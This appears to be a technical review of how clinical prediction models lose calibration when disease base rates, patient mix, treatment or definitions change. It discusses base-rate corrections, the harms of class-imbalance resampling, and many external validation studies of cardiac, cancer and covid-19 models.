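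The patients came from the researchers' own diagram, so the experiment shows what would happen if the diagram were right. Some of its equations were wrong. The original study enrolled only people aged 55 or older, and one estimate made impairment less likely with age. The advantage of using causes also depended on good initial calibration. Random forests that used only direct causes were poorly calibrated initially, and their calibration changed between populations. Models that used all the variables, including consequences, ranked patients better than models that used only causes.

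### Risk factors that the model leaves out

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on which characteristics the model includes. If the model in the age example had left out age and given everyone a risk of 15%, it would be calibrated in the clinic with equal numbers. In the clinic with mostly older patients, it would still predict 15%, but 23% would have the disease. The risks for younger and older patients are the same in both clinics, but the average risk among patients with the same modelled characteristics is different. As in the simulations by Austin and Steyerberg, this problem would not be visible in the original calibration curve.

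An unmeasured factor can also affect both the predictor and the outcome. Smoking, for example, stains fingers yellow and causes lung cancer. Van Amsterdam shows that if a model predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers and the new setting has fewer smokers, neither theorem applies, so both calibration and discrimination can change.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, examines how unmeasured causes affect a single marker, using the example of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In its simplified account, people develop the disease if they have a required cause, U, and either the variant or an alternative cause, V. In the first population, 25% carry the variant, 30% have U and 15% have V, all independently. Carriers need only U, so their risk is 30%. Non-carriers need both U and V, so their risk is 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%.

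In the second population, all three causes are more common, at 30%, 40% and 20%, and the share who develop the disease rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. The table compares three ways of predicting risk there.

| Second population | Risk in carriers | Risk in non-carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Old predictions, unchanged | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Old predictions, corrected for the base rate | 42.9% | 7.6% |
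| All three causes assumed to rise by the same odds ratio | 38.2% | 7.7% |

The unchanged predictions are the worst. They account for the larger number of carriers but imply a base rate of only 12%. They could be right only if U and V were equally common in both populations. The base-rate correction comes much closer, but it isn't exact because sensitivity falls from 69.0% to 68.2% and specificity from 80.4% to 78.2%.

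The numbers are illustrative, and other changes in the causes would favour a different method. In simulations with 10,000 pairs of populations per scenario, Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that no method was best in every scenario. If only the marker's frequency varied, the unchanged predictions were exactly right. If all the causes tended to rise and fall together, correcting for the base rate improved the predictions, and the equal odds ratio method improved them more, as expected, since it assumes that the causes move together.

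Adding predictors reduces the problem without removing it. QRISK3, a British model of cardiovascular risk, has up to 22 predictors. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that its predictions transfer unchanged only if the causes it leaves out, such as environmental exposures and the quality of preventive care, are the same in the new population. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a likely example, in which an American cardiovascular model overestimated risk in a later study. One proposed explanation is that people's intake of salt and trans fats changed in the decades after researchers collected the development data.

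### Changes in treatment, definitions and records

Even when a model includes every risk factor, the risk for patients with given characteristics can change, for example when more of them are treated. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues note that the data behind most models include some patients who had already received the treatment that the model is meant to guide. The predicted risk is therefore an average over treated and untreated patients. If a patient's risk is 20% without a drug and 10% with it, and half of such patients in the data took the drug, the model predicts 15%. In a clinic where 90% take it, the correct average is 11%.

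The mix of patients and the risk for a given patient can change at the same time, as they did for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients had riskier characteristics. They were older, for instance, and more had recently had a heart attack. But the share who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the risk for a patient with given characteristics must have fallen considerably, plausibly because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The O/E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

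This is the opposite of what we would expect from a prognostic model under the causal account. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports the same pattern for a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.71 in the development data and 0.72 in another group of patients, but the calibration intercept in the second group was −1.04. That group had only 100 patients, and its AUC could have been anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83, so the similar AUCs are weak evidence that discrimination was stable. Such cases don't contradict the theorems, because P(Y | X) changed and the first theorem assumes that it doesn't. But they do show that we can't assume a model will stay calibrated just because it is prognostic.

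A new definition of the outcome can change the recorded risk without any change in patients or treatment. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* tested a violence prediction tool in a study that defined the outcome differently and where 11% of patients had it, compared with 1% in the development data. The tool predicted only 18 cases for every 100 that occurred. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a model of heart and metabolic disease that overestimated risk in a later Australian study, where more people took statins and blood pressure drugs and cardiovascular disease was defined differently. It is unclear from the overestimation alone how much each difference contributed.

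Predictors may also be defined differently in different settings. Research studies of prostate cancer record any family history, including a mild case in an elderly distant relative. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, doctors in ordinary practice tend to record it only if it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young, close relative. Two men with the same relatives may therefore be recorded differently, and a "yes" in a clinic's records indicates a higher risk than a "yes" in the research data.

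### Sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence

If the second theorem's assumption held for diagnostic models, a test's sensitivity and specificity would not vary with prevalence. In practice they often do.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain one reason why a test's sensitivity and specificity change with disease frequency. Doctors define many diseases by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. Measurements contain errors, so a test is most likely to misclassify people whose true value is near the cut-off. In a population with lower glucose levels, fewer people have diabetes, and a larger share of those who do are just above the cut-off, so the test misses a larger share of them. Most people without diabetes are far below the cut-off, so a smaller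 share of them get a false positive. In simulations of this kind, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30 percentage points and likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

The choice of patients can matter as much as prevalence. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, researchers test for bacterial infection in clearly infected hospital patients and in orthopaedic patients, and find 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Among ordinary patients, the test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. In a general practice where 10% of patients have the infection, the risk after a positive test is 78% using the first pair of figures and 50% using the second.

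Sensitivity and specificity also vary with prevalence in real studies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Cochrane reviews, which cover many more tests, show a clearer pattern. Across 6,909 studies, the odds that a patient with the disease tested positive were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest. The odds that a patient without the disease tested negative were 0.47 times as high. At those ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence.

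These are associations, and prevalence may not be the cause. Hospitals with more cases may also see more severe ones, or use different standards to confirm the diagnosis. But the pattern matches the age example, where sensitivity rose and specificity fell as older patients became more common. Changes in prevalence between real diagnostic settings therefore seem to involve some covariate shift, and the base-rate correction can adjust predicted risks too much.

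For example, across the studies in one meta-analysis of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, a positive scan was stronger evidence of a clot where clots were rarer. Its likelihood ratio was about 6 at a prevalence of 57% and about 18 at a prevalence of 30%. If a hospital with a prevalence of 30% used the ratio for 57%, it would estimate a 73% risk after a positive scan, while the ratio for its own prevalence gives 89%.

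## Experiments that change the base rate on purpose

When a model fails in a new hospital, the base rate is rarely the only thing that differs. To isolate its effect, researchers can resample patients with known outcomes until the disease has the frequency they want. In another design, they build a model on data from several hospitals and test it on one they left out, which changes the base rate along with any other differences between the hospitals.

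### Resampling by outcome

Suppose a laboratory has tested 1,000 bacterial infections, and 200 are resistant to an antibiotic. Researchers can raise the resistance rate from 20% to 40% by keeping all 200 resistant infections and drawing 300 of the other 800 at random. Apart from chance, random drawing keeps the mix of characteristics the same within each group, so this creates a prior-probability shift. If the model was calibrated at 20%, correcting for the new base rate must keep it calibrated at 40%, again apart from chance.

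An experiment that resamples patients by outcome can measure how large the error is without the correction and expose faults the predictions already had, but it cannot show that real hospitals differ from each other in this way. In the earlier age example, researchers could raise the base rate from 15% to 23% by dropping healthy patients at random, and the correction would then be right. But a real clinic could reach 23% by seeing more older patients, which resampling by outcome cannot reproduce. The original predictions would then still be right without correction.

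### Antibiotic resistance in four hospitals

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used both designs for their models of antibiotic resistance. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic one to three days before laboratory results show whether it will work. The data came from four centres and covered 7.5 million test results, each for one infection and one antibiotic. The researchers left out each centre in turn, trained models on the other three, recalibrated them on different patients from those three, and applied them to the one left out. They then corrected the predictions for the left-out centre's resistance rate and compared the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after.

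The controlled sweep resampled the left-out results to a range of resistance rates. The table compares this sweep with the real centres, where each case is one model at one left-out centre. The last row follows from the two above it.

| Test | Cases | ECE before correction | ECE after correction | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, 40% resistance (median) | – | 0.20 | 0.06 | – |
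| Real centres, all cases (mean) | 20 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 15 |
| Base rate differed by 3 points or more | 5 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 4 |
| Base rate differed by less | 15 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 11 |

The gain was smaller in the real centres mainly because there was less to correct. Across all antibiotics, the share of resistant results ranged from 18% to 23% between centres, far below the 40% in the sweep. In 15 of the 20 cases, the base rate was within 3 percentage points of the training rate, so most of the error must have had other causes.

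The correction also removed a smaller share of the error in the five real cases with a larger gap in base rates, about 40% compared with 70% in the sweep. We would expect this if centres also differ in which patients they see and which bacteria infect them, though five cases are too few to be sure. Even in the sweep, an ECE of 0.06 remained after the correction. Resampling did not change the makeup of the resistant and susceptible groups, so this error probably came from using the models in a different hospital.

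These results are also a best case, because the researchers took the true resistance rate from the test data itself. A hospital using the model would have to rely on its antibiogram, a table of resistance rates from an earlier period. A hospital-wide rate may also not suit every ward. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study in which the share of *E. coli* infections resistant to ciprofloxacin ranged from 5% to 35% between hospital units. They recommend that hospitals choose the period for the antibiogram and fix the resistance rate before testing the correction.

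### When the new base rate is unknown

Along with their correction, Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the new base rate from the model's predictions alone, without outcomes from the new setting. The method starts with the model's average prediction in that setting. In the earlier example of a test that moves from a base rate of 30% to one of 10%, that average is 23.6%. Using 23.6% as the new base rate and correcting every prediction lowers the average to 19.7%. Repeating the step gives 17.1%, then 15.4%, and the estimate eventually settles at the true 10%. The method assumes that the original predictions were calibrated and that only the base rate has changed.

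Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, changed base rates on purpose outside medicine. Typed decision models are AI models that receive a list of possible answers and return a probability for each. The researchers used five public collections of short texts, for tasks such as detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of financial news. They resampled the test texts to match 50 sets of randomly chosen class frequencies. One commercial model, Jev, had no training base rate for these tasks, so they used its average prediction on separate texts instead. A hospital that buys a model without knowing its development data could also use the model's average prediction on separate cases.

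The correction lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, but had no clear effect on the other three collections. Before any shift, Jev was also worst calibrated on these two, with ECEs of 0.095 on financial sentiment and 0.279 on hate speech, so most of the hate speech error remained. Recalibration on texts with known answers reduced the error much more, even though those texts had the original class frequencies. In a wider set of 2,000 simulated shifts, Jev's calibration error grew on average by at most one percentage point more than that of a classifier trained for the task. For these models, moderate changes in base rate mattered less than their existing calibration errors.

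The obvious alternative is to collect outcomes from a few local patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tried this with 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom (23%) died within two years. The models were built on data from another group of patients with a higher death rate. The researchers split the 123 patients at random 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the base rate, 31 to set decision thresholds and 61 to test the result. To make the correction, they added the calibration intercept from the first 31 to every patient's log-odds.

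Thirty-one patients is a very small sample for estimating a base rate. If the true death rate were 23%, chance alone could produce anywhere from 3 to 12 deaths, giving an estimated base rate between 10% and 39%.

The study measured decisions instead of calibration. Its triage system released patients without a doctor's review if it could rule out death within two years, and sent the rest to a doctor. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would wrongly rule out the actual outcome for no more than about 10% of patients.

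The system sent every patient for review when it used uncorrected predictions from a model based on clinical data. After the correction it sent only 42.5%, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall error rate rose only from 8.3% to 9.0%. A limit of 10% across all patients gives little protection to the 23% who die, because the system could miss 44% of them and still meet the limit.

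The correction is not the only reason the system released patients who died. With a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died, both before and after the correction. With the clinical model, setting a separate threshold for patients who die reduced this share to 1.7%, but doctors then had to review 95.6% of all patients. A usable threshold of this kind requires at least nine deaths, but a sample of 31 patients contained seven on average.

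### When the base rate changes in one group

Parikh and colleagues changed the base rate only among women. They took a collection of chest X-rays and removed half of the women who had fluid in the lungs. In a separate task, they removed half of the women with an enlarged heart. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on other X-rays altered in the same way.

With ordinary training, calibration-in-the-large differed by only 1 percentage point between men and women in both tasks. The models did not receive the patient's sex, but they could infer it from the X-ray. A separate classifier recovered sex from the models' internal representation of the image with an AUC of 0.98. The models could therefore learn that women in these data had a lower risk.

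The researchers then trained models to hide sex in that representation, which some developers do to try to make a model fairer. The difference in calibration between men and women grew to 10 percentage points for fluid in the lungs and 7 for an enlarged heart. For fluid in the lungs, the calibration intercepts of the two sexes differed by 0.80, so correcting the predicted odds for one sex required a multiplier 2.2 times as large as for the other. The overall AUC fell by only 0.01, so checking discrimination would not have revealed the harm.

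The researchers also tested the effect of changing base rates after training, using non-medical data such as income and credit records. They trained models on data in which two groups had equal base rates, then removed up to 75% of the positive cases from one group in the test data. For models trained to have similar error rates in both groups, the difference in error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the calibration gap grew. The theory of prior-probability shift predicts this result, but the researchers had created exactly that kind of shift by removing positive cases.

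### A very rare cancer

Resampling is especially useful for rare diseases, because a test set with a realistic base rate would contain very few cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer and precancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has altered the lining of the gullet. Doctors regularly inspect the lining with a camera. Eleven teams submitted models. The test set had 23,176 images without cancer or precancerous changes and 3,232 with them, a base rate of 12%. To imitate routine practice, the organisers repeatedly drew smaller samples of the abnormal images, leaving one abnormal image for every 100 normal ones.

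The researchers set each model's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the abnormal images. With the best model, 32% of the flagged images in the full test set were abnormal, which is about two false alarms for each correct one. At the realistic base rate, 3.5% were abnormal, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one. The model's AUC of 0.92 in the full test set does not reflect this difference.

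Bayes' theorem predicts almost the same fall. In the full set, the odds that a flagged image was abnormal were 0.32/0.68 = 0.47, and the odds for any image were 3,232/23,176 = 0.14. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3.4 for a flag. Multiplying that by the new odds of 1 to 100 gives odds of 0.034, or a probability of 3.3%. The match confirms the arithmetic but was inevitable, because the organisers had changed only the number of abnormal images.

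The competition did not measure calibration, and only two teams explicitly recalibrated their predictions. One of them won, but its win is not evidence for recalibration, because both teams' methods kept the images in the same order of risk and all the competition's measures depended only on that order.

RARE25 also shows how much resampling can leave out. The training images came from two Dutch centres, while the images the organisers kept back came from 12. One team's model had an AUC of about 0.95 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.77 on a separate set from the organisers. A change in base rate alone doesn't alter the AUC, so either the images themselves differed or the original estimate was too optimistic.

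### False base rates created in training

Many developers change the base rate in their training data without intending an experiment. When a disease is rare, a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone can be 99% accurate, and a real model may seldom give anyone a risk above 50%. Developers often treat the shortage of patients with the disease, which they call class imbalance, as a problem and balance the training data so that half the patients have the disease. This gives the model a false base rate of 50%.

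Researchers commonly change the base rate in three ways. Random undersampling discards patients without the disease, and random oversampling duplicates patients with it. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial patients with the disease whose characteristics fall between those of real ones. For example, it might use two real patients aged 60 and 70 to create one aged 64.

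van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated all three methods for logistic regression. They varied the event rate, the number of predictors and the size of the training set, giving 24 scenarios, and ran each one 2,000 times. They tested every model on 100,000 simulated patients with the original event rate. They also built models to diagnose cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary. The table compares their results with the calibration intercept that the base-rate formula predicts for a model trained at 50%.

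| Data | Real event rate | Intercept predicted by the formula | Intercept found after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |

At an event rate of 1%, a model with a calibration intercept of −4.60 predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose real risk is 1%. Without balancing, the median intercepts in the simulations were between −0.05 and 0.03.

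Balancing didn't improve discrimination. In the simulations, it never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered the AUC because it discards data. For the ovarian tumours, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whatever the method.

Balancing the data helped the model find more cancers at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold had a similar effect. Without balancing, the model identified 31% of the cancers at a threshold of 50%, with a specificity of 96%. Either balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19% gave a sensitivity of 69% to 75% and a specificity of 74% to 78%. The balanced models were also worse for decisions based on the predicted risk. If doctors had used them to refer women for specialist surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more, the result would have been worse than referring nobody.

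Adding a constant to the log-odds corrected the average prediction in nearly all the simulations. The exception was a model with 24 predictors, fitted after undersampling had left an average of 25 patients with the event and 25 without. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also produced calibration slopes below 1, which adding a constant cannot correct.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms, including random forests, and compared four balancing methods with no balancing in 18 scenarios. The models without balancing were calibrated at least as well as the balanced ones in every scenario. The balanced models overestimated risk, and recalibration couldn't always correct this.

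One reason may be that SMOTE's artificial patients alter the mix of characteristics among patients with the disease, which changes the likelihood ratios as well as the base rate. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that the base-rate formula repaired predictions after undersampling but not after SMOTE. Liu tested random forests and gradient boosting, which also combines many decision trees, on five public datasets.

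Liu is otherwise more favourable to SMOTE, which raised the ECE by only 0.009 on average. Undersampling raised it from 0.008 to 0.395 in a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one. Liu attributes this mostly to the small training sets that undersampling leaves. But balancing the classes alone multiplies the predicted odds by 70, which turns a risk of 1.4% into 50%. The base-rate formula also corrected the error, which it could not have done if small samples were the main cause.

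Results from real patients agree with the simulations on the main point. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar in intensive care. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. None of the three rebalancing methods improved the AUC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

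*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites a larger test in which researchers developed 1,566 models on four health databases and validated them externally. Oversampling and undersampling generally failed to raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks. None of the 76 papers the review searched had used a calibration plot, the ECE or the Brier score to evaluate a balancing method, which suggests why the practice has lasted.

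## Validation in other places and later years

Researchers do not control the base rate in an ordinary external validation, and the patients, their treatment and how doctors record both may change along with it. These studies are the best evidence of how large calibration errors are in practice, but weaker evidence of what causes them.

### Chest pain patients at 25 European sites

Feger, Ibes and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical pre-test probability for obstructive coronary artery disease*, tested two models on 1,440 patients with stable chest pain. The patients came from 25 sites in 16 countries that took part in the pilot study for the DISCHARGE trial. The models were Diamond and Forrester's from 1979 and the 2011 update by Genders and colleagues. About 32% of the patients had coronary disease, but the 1979 model predicted about 59% and the update about 47%.

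Prevalence ranged from 15% to 49% across sites. Some of this variation was chance, because most sites contributed only about 60 patients. If the true prevalence had been 32% everywhere, samples of that size would still have ranged from about 20% to 44%. But the sites still differed after the researchers adjusted for predicted risk. By their estimate, a patient with a 32% risk at an average site would have a risk of about 25% at a site one standard deviation below average and 41% at one standard deviation above.

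The type of test made a larger difference. Doctors had referred about half the patients for catheter angiography and the others for a CT scan.

| | Catheter angiography | CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 715 | 725 |
| Share with typical chest pain | 53% | 35% |
| Average prediction, 1979 model | 65% | 51% |
| Average prediction, 2011 update | 53% | 43% |
| Share with coronary disease | 45% | 19% |
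| O/E ratio, 2011 update | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Genders and colleagues had built the update on patients referred for catheter angiography, and it predicted the frequency of disease much more accurately for such patients than for those referred for CT. The CT patients were younger and fewer had typical pain, so the update's average prediction for them was 10 percentage points lower, but the share who had disease was 27 points lower. Age, sex and type of pain therefore explained well under half of the difference in disease frequency. Doctors probably chose between the tests partly on information the model doesn't use, such as earlier test results.

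In 2019 the European Society of Cardiology replaced the probabilities in its guidelines with much lower ones from three more recent groups of patients. Bing, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities*, compared the new probabilities with the CT results of 1,613 patients in SCOT-HEART, a British trial. They concluded that the new probabilities slightly underestimated the disease. They also give the number of patients for each combination of age group, sex and type of pain, so we can multiply these numbers by the guideline probabilities to predict how many patients would have the disease.

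| Type of pain | Cases predicted, 2013 guideline | Cases predicted, 2019 guideline | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 394 | 168 | 229 |
| Atypical | 141 | 54 | 66 |
| Non-anginal | 162 | 54 | 64 |
| All patients | 697 | 275 | 359 |

(The 2019 column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ratio of observed to expected cases (O/E) rose from 0.51 with the old probabilities to 1.30 with the new ones. In percentage points, the new guideline underestimated disease only slightly, predicting it in 17% of patients when scans found it in 22%. But that is still 30% more cases than predicted, and most of the underestimate was among patients with typical pain.

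Differences in definition may account for part of this. SCOT-HEART counted a major artery as obstructed if it had lost more than 70% of its cross-sectional area, which in a round vessel means about 45% of its diameter. Two of the three groups behind the new guideline used a slightly stricter threshold, 50% of the diameter, but also counted narrowings in smaller vessels. The third group, from a Danish hospital, used a stricter definition based on 70% of the diameter or on whether the narrowing needed treatment. Stricter thresholds would have reduced the amount of disease SCOT-HEART recorded, while including smaller vessels would have increased it, so it is hard to tell how much the trial would have recorded under the guideline's definitions.

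A model's calibration can also differ between men and women. *Computed tomography coronary angiography accuracy in women and men* reports results for the Duke risk score in 570 patients at low to intermediate risk. The score predicted disease in 65% of the men, and 64% had it. It predicted disease in 45% of the women, and 61% had it. The O/E ratio for the whole group was about 1.12, which understates the error in women and overstates it in men.

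### More disease in Innsbruck, but risks still too high

The coronary model tested in Innsbruck shows that guessing the direction of an error from base rates can be wrong. Van Calster and colleagues report that 31% of the patients in the model's development data had coronary disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with the intercept of −1.04 and slope of 0.63 given earlier, although the two percentages alone would lead a reader to expect underestimation.

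These results come from *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model* by Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues (2017). They attribute the intercept to a lower prevalence than the model predicted, so they evidently mean the calibration intercept with the slope held at 1. If they had meant the constant fitted jointly with the slope, the fitted line would be −1.04 + 0.63 × predicted log-odds, and the model would still have overestimated risk for every prediction above 6%. Judging from the intercept and the spread of the predictions, the average prediction was probably between 60% and 65%.

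The 31% is a misleading comparison because it pools patients referred for catheter angiography with patients referred for CT. All the Innsbruck patients had catheter angiography, and the model has a separate term for the setting. In the development hospitals with that setting, 60% of patients had coronary disease. Edlinger and colleagues compare their 44% with this figure, which correctly shows that disease was less common in Innsbruck.

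Correcting from the wrong base rate would have made calibration worse. Correcting from 31% to 44% with the base-rate formula adds 0.56 to every patient's log-odds, which would have worsened the calibration intercept from −1.04 to −1.60. Correcting from 60% to 44% subtracts 0.65, which would have improved the intercept to −0.39, but the model would still have overestimated risk.

Much of the remaining error may come from how doctors recorded chest pain. In the development data, typical pain had to meet three criteria, but the Innsbruck records used a simpler chest pain category that included 61% of patients. Typical pain multiplied the odds of disease by 7.4 in the original model, but chest pain as recorded in Innsbruck multiplied them by only 1.7. For a patient whose risk would be 30% without pain, the first multiplier gives a risk of 76% and the second gives 42%. A model that treats all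 recorded chest pain as typical will therefore greatly overestimate many patients' risk.

The AUC also suggests that the predictors worked less well in Innsbruck. It was 0.69, but it would have been 0.80 among these patients if the model's risks had been correct. Because 0.80 is about the same as the AUC in the development data, a narrower mix of patients can't explain the fall.

If the Innsbruck patients had been much younger or healthier than those in the development data, their average prediction would have been lower, and even the better-matched base rate could have given the wrong direction.

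### A hospital where patients stay longer

In Innsbruck, both the total and the spread of the predictions were wrong. A model from October 2026 comes closer to being wrong only in the total. In *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would spend more than 12 days in hospital after repair of an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. The model uses age, diabetes, two blood tests, aneurysm width and features that a neural network extracts from CT scans.

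Researchers built a model to predict the risk of a long stay using 556 patients at one Chinese hospital, then tested it on 232 patients at another. The AUC was 0.97 at the first hospital and 0.96 at the second. The calibration slope at the second hospital was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.09), so the true slope may have been 1. But the intercept was 1.63, so the patients' real odds of a long stay were about five times the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 36%.

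Long stays were more common at the second hospital (82 of 232 patients, 35%) than at the first (114 of 556, 21%). But this difference alone would have produced an intercept of 0.75, which is less than half the actual intercept and below its confidence interval of 0.91 to 2.36.

Sensitivity and specificity also differed between the hospitals, which is further evidence that more than the base rate changed. With a threshold of 30%, the model flagged 91% of the long-stay patients at the first hospital but 73% at the second. It flagged 6% of the other patients at the first hospital and 3% at the second. Neither percentage would change under prior-probability shift. Both would fall if the second hospital tended to keep every kind of patient longer, because more patients with low predictions would then have long stays. Sensitivity may also have fallen partly because the researchers chose the threshold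 to suit the first hospital's patients.

The middle half of patients stayed 10 to 12 days at the first hospital and 11.5 to 13 days at the second. If doctors at one hospital usually send patients home a day later, many could cross a 12-day cut-off without being any sicker. Hu and colleagues suggest that the likely causes include differences in discharge policy, care around the operation and referral, along with family support and access to rehabilitation, which they did not measure.

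### One model in many hospitals

Testing a model in one new hospital gives little idea of how well calibrated it will be in the next. Van Calster and colleagues describe how a model that predicts death among hospital patients with covid-19 performed in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. If the model predicted 20 deaths among 100 patients, a new hospital might see between about 5 and 38.

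The calibration slope was more consistent, averaging 0.50 with a prediction interval from 0.34 to 0.66. The model's predictions would therefore almost certainly be too extreme in a new hospital, but it was much less certain whether they would be too high or too low overall. We would expect this pattern if the low slope came mainly from the model itself, for instance from overfitting, while the overall error depended on local conditions.

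Combining data from several hospitals can also hide a model's failure at one of them. *Development and evaluation of a lymph node invasion risk prediction model* presents a model built in Oslo to predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers tested it on patients from two other hospitals and on later patients in Oslo.

| Patients | AUC | Scaled Brier score | Calibration |
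|---|---|---|---|
| San Raffaele, Italy | 0.83 | 0.22 | Risks somewhat too low |
| St. Olav's, Norway | 0.54 | −0.17 | Poor |
| Oslo, later patients | 0.80 | 0.20 | Risks tended to be too high |
| All three together | 0.75 | 0.15 | – |

A scaled Brier score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than giving everyone the base rate. The combined results were similar to those from internal validation, but at St. Olav's the model ranked patients only slightly better than chance. Its predictions there were also worse than the base rate, although the confidence interval for the scaled Brier score (−0.46 to 0.07) includes 0.

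Base rates can differ greatly between types of hospital, even when researchers recruit patients in the same way. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The AUCs of the models tested were 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. A pure prior-probability shift would have left the AUCs the same, so the tumours or the patients probably differed as well.

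### Pooled results for cardiovascular models

The largest body of evidence concerns models of future heart disease and stroke. Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, reviewed 112 external validations from 38 studies. The validations tested two Framingham models, from 1998 and 2002, and the pooled cohort equations of 2013, all American models of ten-year risk. The researchers could include 74 of these validations in their analysis of O/E ratios.

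All three models overestimated risk on average, in both men and women. Pooled O/E ratios ranged from 0.58, for men with either Framingham model, to 0.79, for women with the 2002 model. About 58 to 79 events therefore occurred for every 100 predicted. These averages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.43 to 0.73 for men with the 1998 model and 0.60 to 0.97 for women with the 2002 model.

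The ratios also varied considerably between studies, and some were above 1. The 1998 model predicted too few events among people in their seventies. It also predicted too few among healthy siblings of people with early heart disease, probably because siblings share risk factors that the model leaves out. The pooled cohort equations predicted too few events in some Chinese and Korean populations.

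The average calibration slope was close to 1 for most of the models, which suggests that the main error was in the overall level of risk. The exception was the pooled cohort equations for women, with a slope of about 0.8. Damen and colleagues also found that overestimation was worse in people at high risk. This is consistent with a slope of 1, because the same proportional error in odds is larger in percentage points at a risk of 20% than at 5%.

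The quality of the studies limits what we can conclude from these averages. Damen and colleagues judged 84% of the validations in the O/E analysis to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because researchers had left out people with missing data. About a third had less than ten years of follow-up, so their ten-year ratios usually had to be extrapolated. However, the pooled results did not depend noticeably on study quality.

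A test of many more models gave worse results for the slope. In *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021) tested 63 models from a Tufts Medical Center registry on participants in four large clinical trials, for a total of 88 model-trial pairs. The median AUC fell from 0.77 in the development data to 0.63 in the trials. About half of this fall came from the narrower mix of patients in the trials, and the rest from errors in the models.

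The median calibration slope was 0.62, so the typical model's predictions were much too extreme. The average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal was typically 60% of the outcome rate, which would be 6 percentage points in a trial where 10% of people had the outcome. Adjusting only the general level of risk typically removed a little over half of this error, so the slope and shape of the curve also contributed to it.

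The choice of models and patients may explain why these slopes were lower than in the review by Damen and colleagues. That review covered three widely used models in the general population, while the Tufts researchers tested any published model that fitted the trial data. Trials also select unusual groups. For example, everyone in one of the four trials had diabetes.

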